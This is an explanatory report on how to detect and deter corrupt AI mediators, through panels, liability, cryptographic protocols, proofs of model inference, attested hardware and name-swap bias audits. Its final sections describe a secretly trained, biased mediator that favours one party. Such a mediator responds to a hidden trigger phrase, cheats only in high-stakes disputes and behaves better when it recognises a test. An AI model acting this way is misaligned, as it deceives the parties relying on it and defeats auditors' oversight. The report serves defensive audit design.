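Another remedy, with uncertain results, is to tell the model about a conflict of interest. When So and Imas told models to identify conflicts before making a recommendation, the effect of the bonus fell by about 25%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Explicitly instructing models not to let the bonus influence the recommendation cut the effect by 81%, but somebody has to know about the conflict and want to remove it to give that instruction.

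### Several mediators and public rules

With several mediators, a party has to corrupt more than one. Suppose each mediator has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and three of them decide by majority. The chance that at least two are corrupt is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

But if each mediator on the panel knows the parties' secrets, the chance that at least one is corrupt and could leak them is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A panel therefore increases the risk of leaks, even though it is a good defence against corrupt decisions.

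The calculation also assumes that the mediators are independent. Three copies of one model, run by one company, would tend to share the same biases and be exposed to any corrupt employees there. The choice of members can bias even a mixed panel. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that gave every model family equal weight. A party that chooses the panel may therefore be able to bias the outcome without bribing anyone.

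Public rules help if the parties can also see enough to notice when the mediator breaks them. Publishing all the bids would expose a false second-highest bid, and publishing who delegated and what the mediator did for them would expose the secret favour in the public goods game. But Akbarpour and Li point out that mobile operators may not want rivals to learn what a band of spectrum is worth to them, and that several European countries kept losing bids secret even after their spectrum auctions.

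Where full publication isn't possible, parties can look for patterns over time. In chicken, a driver who obeys an honest mediator's instruction to yield should see the rival yield half the time. The chance of the rival daring on seven such occasions in a row is below 1% if the mediator is honest. An ally can avoid suspicion by using the leak only occasionally, but this reduces its gain.

### Liability

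Liability deters a corrupt mediator if the expected penalty is larger than the bribe. In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim loses 2 from a betrayal, and the ally will pay a bribe of at most 1 for it. If the mediator has to compensate the victim in full, the bribe isn't worth taking when the chance of getting caught is above one half. In chicken, the ally gains 0.33 from the leak and the victim loses 1.33, so full compensation deters the mediator if the chance of getting caught is above one quarter.

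Compensation deters betrayal in these games because the victim loses more than the ally gains. If a mediator instead moves $100 from one party to the other, the ally could pay a bribe of almost $100. Compensation of $100 would then deter the mediator only if the mediator was nearly certain to get caught. If victims detect one case in ten, the penalty has to be about $1,000 to deter betrayal.

An AI mediator has no money to pay damages, so the company that runs it must be liable for collusion. A small company might go bankrupt instead of paying, but the parties can ask it to deposit a bond before the mediation begins. The party that colluded with the mediator should be liable too, since otherwise it keeps its gain while the company pays. Making both liable would also give each a reason to fear that the other will confess. Proving the collusion is the hardest part, especially when every message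 the victim received has an innocent explanation.

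## Verifying a mediator or replacing it with a protocol

Collusion is hard to prove afterwards, so the parties would be safer if they could check the mediator while it works, or do without one.

The two firms whose warehouse schedule the mediator chose may want to know which rule it uses, whether it applied that rule to their reports, whether it kept each firm's report from the other, and whether the rule is fair. Evidence on one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a mediator can apply the agreed rule correctly and then sell one firm's secrets, or keep every secret while applying a rule that favours one firm. Cryptography and secure hardware can help with the rule, its execution and confidentiality, but much less with fairness.

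### Two drivers without a mediator

In the game of chicken, a mediator that privately tells each driver to yield or dare can raise their average payoff from 4.67 to 5. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) showed that the drivers can get the same result without the mediator by exchanging encrypted messages. Their method works for any correlated equilibrium of a two-player game.

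The drivers start with the list the mediator would have drawn from: both yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. They need to pick one line at random so that each driver learns only its own half of that line. One driver acts as the Preparer and the other as the Chooser.

1. The Preparer shuffles the three lines, encrypts each half of each line separately, and sends the result to the Chooser. Only the Preparer can decrypt it.
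2. The Chooser picks a line without being able to read it. It re-encrypts the Preparer's half, which changes how the code looks but not the message inside, and sends it back.
3. The Preparer decrypts this and learns its own recommendation. It then reveals the Chooser's half of every line, in shuffled order, with the random numbers it used to encrypt them.
4. The Chooser looks up the line it picked. It repeats the encryption to check that the Preparer revealed the true contents.

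Suppose the Chooser's half is "yield". Two of the three lines have the Chooser yield, and it can't tell which of them it picked, so it still thinks the Preparer is equally likely to yield or dare. The re-encryption also hides from the Preparer which line its half came from.

Either driver could try to cheat. The Preparer could send a list in which every line tells the Preparer to dare, and the Chooser could send back its own encryption of "yield" and then dare. So the protocol makes each driver prove that it followed its step. The Preparer gives a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted list is a shuffled copy of the agreed one, which convinces the Chooser that this is true without revealing anything else. The Chooser gives a similar proof that what it sent back came from the list.

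This takes five messages and about 1.5 × n × k re-encryptions, where n is the number of lines and k is a security setting. With three lines and k = 100, that is about 450 operations, which is trivial for a computer. The drivers can also list "both yield" twice to use the better rule, which averages 5.25.

The protocol depends on encryption. Dodis and colleagues cite a proof by Bárány that two players with unlimited computing power, who could break any code, can reach only mixtures of ordinary equilibria by talking. The protocol also can replace only a mediator that gives advice, so it can't help two players in the prisoner's dilemma.

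### Punishing a player who stops

The Preparer learns its recommendation first, so if it is told to yield, it can stop the protocol before the Chooser learns anything. Dodis and colleagues deter this by having the other player limit the cheat's payoff as much as it can. In chicken, the honest driver dares, so the cheat gets at most 2, whereas obeying an instruction to yield would have averaged 4.

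This threat is believable in chicken. If the honest driver is going to dare, the cheat does best by yielding, and the honest driver then gets 7. In other games, the punishment also hurts the punisher. Suppose each driver could also block the road, which would give the blocker −11 and the other driver −10. Blocking would then be the harshest punishment, so the protocol would call for it, but the honest driver would do better with any other action. A driver who realises this can stop the protocol without fear of being blocked. Game theorists call such a punishment an empty threat, and Dodis and colleagues acknowledged the problem.

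The usual remedy is to require each player's plan to be the best one after anything that might happen. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) explains why this is too strict for encrypted messages. For any particular message, some small program happens to contain the answer, so no single program does best after every message. The paper instead allows a player to play badly in some situations, as long as the other player couldn't gain by calling its bluff.

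Their own protocol meets this standard by using ordinary equilibria as punishments. The two users who must split up between a fast and a slow line can use it to toss a coin for the fast one. The first user picks heads or tails at random and sends its choice in a sealed code that it can open later but not change. The second user announces heads or tails, and the first then opens its choice. If the two match, the first user gets the fast line. If either user stops early, both switch to the equilibrium that is worst for the one who stopped. The first user can tell whether it has lost before it opens its choice, but refusing to open a losing choice would leave it no better off than taking the slow line.

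The proof covers only rules that mix ordinary equilibria, and only if no other such mixture would be better for both players. That includes the coin toss but not the rule with three equally likely outcomes in chicken, because that rule gives the drivers a higher total payoff than any mixture of ordinary equilibria. So there is no guarantee in the games where private recommendations achieve something that a public coin toss can't.

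### How many agents it takes

A larger group can share a mediator's work so that no member learns the others' secrets. Suppose three firms want to know their combined cost, which they know is below 100. A firm with a cost of 40 splits it into three random-looking numbers, such as 75, 90 and 75. These add up to 240, which counts as 40 because the firms have agreed to keep only the last two digits. The firm keeps one number and gives one to each of the others, who learn nothing from it. When all three have done this, each firm adds up the numbers it holds and announces the sum. The firms then add the three sums together, and the last two digits of the result are their combined cost.

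A firm that announced a false sum would spoil the result. More elaborate protocols give the agents overlapping pieces of each secret so the honest ones can detect and correct errors, but these protocols need more agents. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, complete their earlier work with Gonen on how many agents are needed. They assume that up to k agents may collude for their own gain, and that up to t others may do anything because they are faulty or malicious or have unknown motives.

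| Number of agents must exceed | What else the agents need | Minimum if k = 1 and t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **3k + 3t** | Nothing | 7 |
| **2k + 3t** | Knowledge of each other's payoffs, and a punishment | 6 |
| **2k + 2t** | A broadcast channel, so that everyone gets the same message | 5 |
| **k + 3t** | Cryptography | 5 |
| **k + t** | Cryptography, and a trusted registry of who owns which key | 3 |

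The punishment in the second row is a plan the remaining agents can use to make everyone worse off than if nobody had cheated. In the last three rows, the protocol only approximates the mediator, so an agent might still gain a tiny amount by cheating. Abraham and colleagues also prove that these thresholds can't be lowered in general, because in some games the listed tools aren't enough with fewer agents.

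With two rivals, either of whom may cheat, k = 1 and t = 0, so only the last two rows apply. The rivals must use cryptography and accept a small error. In some two-player games, they must also exchange messages for longer when the payoffs change or when they want a smaller error. Three agents with a suitable punishment can avoid this. Two rivals also have nobody else to finish the calculation if one of them quits.

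The thresholds refer to the number of colluding agents, not the number of owners. A firm that registers five agents has a coalition of five, so a group of programs on an open network may be much less safe than its size suggests.

Abraham and colleagues accept that agents using their protocols, instead of trusting a mediator, must trust that nobody can intercept their private messages, and sometimes that the registry of keys is accurate. Three companies could simply hire an auditing firm as their mediator. The protocols are more attractive online, where groups form too quickly to find a mediator that everyone trusts.

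### Proving obedience to a hidden rule

These protocols assume that everyone knows the rule, but sometimes the party that sets it wants to keep it secret. The poet Goethe did this to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his works. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price. If the publisher offered at least that much, he would buy the work at Goethe's price, so he had no reason to offer less than the work was worth to him. But the lawyer leaked the price to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that amount.

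*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) tells this story and shows how to replace the lawyer with a protocol. The seller first sends the buyer a commitment to the price, which works like a sealed envelope. The buyer then states a value. If the price is at or below that value, the seller reveals it and the sale goes through. Otherwise, the seller proves, without revealing the price, that it is higher than the buyer's value.

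To make the commitment, the seller writes the price in binary, as a string of zeros and ones. Everyone knows a prime number q and two other numbers, g and h. For each digit, the seller picks a secret exponent r and sends

gʳ mod q for a 0, or hʳ mod q for a 1,

where "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q. For example, let q = 7, g = 2 and h = 4. Since 2² = 4 and 4¹ = 4, a commitment of 4 could hide either digit, so the buyer learns nothing from it. With such small numbers, the seller could also cheat by opening it either way. With primes hundreds of digits long, finding the second exponent would take far more computing power than anyone has, so the seller can open each digit only as it was written.

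Suppose the price can be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $7. The seller has committed to $6, which is 110 in binary, and the buyer states a value of $4. The seller has to prove that the price is at least $5, or 101. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 if its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. The seller proves that the first digit is 1, and that it could open one of the other two as a 1, without showing which. The buyer learns only that the price is above $4, which means it is $5, $6 or $7.

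The same approach works for any rule that can be written as a calculation. The designer can also prove in advance that the rule has a certain property, such as never rewarding lies. In an earlier version of the paper, Canetti and colleagues extended the method to private recommendations. Whoever draws the recommendations can keep the rule secret and still prove that the draw was fair and that following them is in each player's interest. A smartwatch has enough computing power to run the simple pricing examples.

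The method protects the designer's secrets, but the players still have to disclose their own information. Its security also depends on current computers being unable to do certain calculations, and a large quantum computer would break the version described here. The proof covers only the step from the reports to the result, so an auctioneer can still invent a bid and apply the rule correctly to it. Bidders therefore also need evidence that every bid came from a real bidder.

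Canetti and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs are hard to apply in practice because it is often unclear exactly what to prove. For example, "this settlement is fair" is usually not a precise statement, unlike "no bidder gains by lying."

### Proving what a language model did

A mediator that reads the parties' own accounts of a dispute probably needs a language model, which would make its rule a calculation with billions of numbers. Until recently, proving that such a calculation was done correctly took a great deal of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a 2024 system, which took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

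The cost has since fallen sharply. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs 6.4 cents, which is negligible in most commercial disputes. Anyone can check it in about 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Proving times still vary widely. Without a graphics processor, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took between 104 and 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens on versions of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

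The proof requires exact arithmetic, so Solberg replaces the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The two versions assign the highest probability to the same next token 86% of the time. On two other models, the change lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics by less than two percentage points. The parties should test the whole-number version, since that is the one that will mediate.

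Confidentiality is a bigger problem. Solberg's proof shows that a model produced a particular text from a particular prompt, but it also reveals some of the calculation. If the prompt contains both sides' secrets, neither side can check the proof without seeing the other's secrets. An independent auditor could check it for them, as Solberg intends. The model's parameters should also be public already, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal them.

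According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve system can keep the weights hidden and has proved outputs of a model with 400 billion parameters. But its standard proof covers only one token, and a reply that has been cut short passes as complete. An operator could use this to delete the last sentence of a mediator's warning. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a version for commercial services that fixes the hidden weights before any proof begins. Fixing them takes about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

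Spot checks take much less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the operator commits to every step of the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals one path through the network. A single check can miss a small change, so this method is best for an operator that handles many disputes and would lose its business if caught.

### Secure hardware

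Secure hardware is the other way to show what a mediator ran. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which encrypts its memory and keeps out all other software, including the operator's. The hardware can also produce an attestation, which is signed evidence of which program it is running.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains how attestation works. The party checking the machine sends it a random number. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs the hash and the random number with a key locked inside the chip. The party checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. The random number shows that the attestation isn't a copy of an old one. In Duddu and He's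 design, the machine also signs hashes of the model's weights, each party's input and the output.

In tests, attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time, after about a minute to hash the weights. In earlier benchmarks, running a model inside secure hardware slowed it by less than 7%. Purely cryptographic methods that keep the data hidden from everyone while the model runs are far slower. One takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

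Attested hardware could help when a mediator must abandon talks even though one more proposal would succeed. The parties can check beforehand that the program contains the instruction to quit, and the operator can't change the program without changing its hash.

The parties must trust the chip's manufacturer, however, because anyone with its signing keys could forge attestations. An operator may also learn secrets from side channels, which are physical traces of the computation such as its timing or power use. For example, the time a mediator takes to reply might reveal the length of the reply. Duddu and He make every answer take the same time, but they do not study other attacks on the hardware.

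### A language model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a constrained model where cryptography would take too much computation or the task is too vague to write as a calculation. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, what each may submit and what the model may answer. For example, two research groups might want to know whether they are working on the same question without revealing their projects. Each submits a list of its ideas, the model answers only whether the lists overlap, and the system then erases everything.

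The model must be honest and capable enough for the task, and it must keep no memory between uses. The parties must also be able to verify the limits on what goes in and out. To illustrate the ideal, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to wipe its memory.

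A mediator could use this design to tell a buyer and a seller whether any price would suit them both. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a buyer who can keep changing its own limit and asking again can find the seller's lowest price. If that price is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023, ten questions are enough, because each answer halves the range. The parties would therefore have to restrict the number of questions as well as the answers.

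Shumailov and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Confidence in a model rests on judgement, without the mathematical proofs that cryptography provides. A task described in ordinary language may have no exact correct answer to prove. Side channels remain a danger. Full attestation requires sharing the code and the model, which a company may refuse to do. If the parties use an openly available model instead, an attacker can practise on a private copy.

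Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether a model could check solutions to a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct solutions. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results are weak evidence about today's models. But the researchers noticed that the model wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself. This is another reason to leave a mediator's exact calculations to ordinary code.

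Duddu and He built a working system along these lines and found that secure hardware alone doesn't keep secrets, because the model can reveal them in its answers. In one test, parties asked three models questions about a private document. When the questions were designed to extract sensitive details, two of the models revealed some every time and the third did so 57% of the time. They then trained the models to resist such questions and had a second model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. The rate of exact disclosures fell to about 1%, or at most 3% counting paraphrases.

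The count of paraphrases may be too low, because the same type of model judged them and checked the answers, so both checks may miss the same leaks. If each attempt has a 1% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak after 100 independent attempts is 63%. The extra check takes 8.6 seconds, while writing the answer takes two or three.

### Why proof of execution doesn't show impartiality

A cryptographic proof or an attestation can show that a particular set of weights produced a settlement, but not that the weights are impartial. If one party had secretly trained the model to favour its own side, the proof would still be valid, because the biased model did produce the settlement. The parties can read and judge a rule such as "cooperate if both players delegate, and otherwise defect", but nobody can reliably do this with billions of weights.

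The parties can instead test how the model behaves. In a name-swap audit, an auditor collects disputes in which the mediator must choose between two settlements, one better for each party. The auditor tosses a coin for each dispute to decide whether to swap the parties' names. Each name is then equally likely to be attached to the stronger case, so an impartial mediator should favour each name half the time on average.

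Suppose the mediator actually favours one name 55% of the time. The number of cases needed to detect this is about

[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5)]² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 limits the risk of accusing an impartial mediator to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the biased one. The required sample size rises steeply as the bias gets smaller.

| How often the mediator favours its ally | Cases needed |
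|---|---|
| **60%** | 190 |
| **55%** | 780 |
| **52%** | 4,900 |
| **51%** | 19,600 |

The auditor can often use fewer disputes by running each one twice, swapping the names the second time. Suppose the mediator always gives the same answer to the same text, decides nine disputes in ten on the facts, and favours its ally in the tenth, whichever side the ally is on. The ally then wins 55% of all runs. About 80 disputes, or 160 runs, are enough to detect this bias, because six disputes in which the ally wins both runs, and none in which its rival does, would be strong evidence of it. If the answers vary at random from run to run, the auditor may need the full 780 runs.

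Passing this audit shows only that the names make little difference. A mediator that favours sellers over buyers would pass, because the seller keeps the advantage whatever its name. So would a mediator that favours one party's writing style, or a secret phrase that its ally puts in every submission. To catch these last two biases, the auditor would also have to reword both submissions. Whether the mediator is too generous to sellers is a question of fairness that the parties have to settle themselves.

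A mediator can also pass by cheating only when the stakes are high. Suppose it always favours its ally in disputes worth more than $1 million, which make up one case in 200, and is impartial in the rest. Its ally wins 50.25% of all cases, and detecting that bias would take more than 300,000 cases. A sample of 780 would include only about four of the large disputes. The ally would win all four, but that would also happen one time in 16 with an impartial mediator.

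The auditor should therefore test large disputes separately, preferably real ones, since a mediator might behave better in cases it recognises as tests. If the parties let the auditor see their submissions, the auditor can rerun a settled dispute on the attested model with the names swapped and the text reworded. One changed result proves little, because the outcome of a close case can depend on small differences in wording. But if the changes repeatedly go against the same party, the mediator was probably favouring that party.
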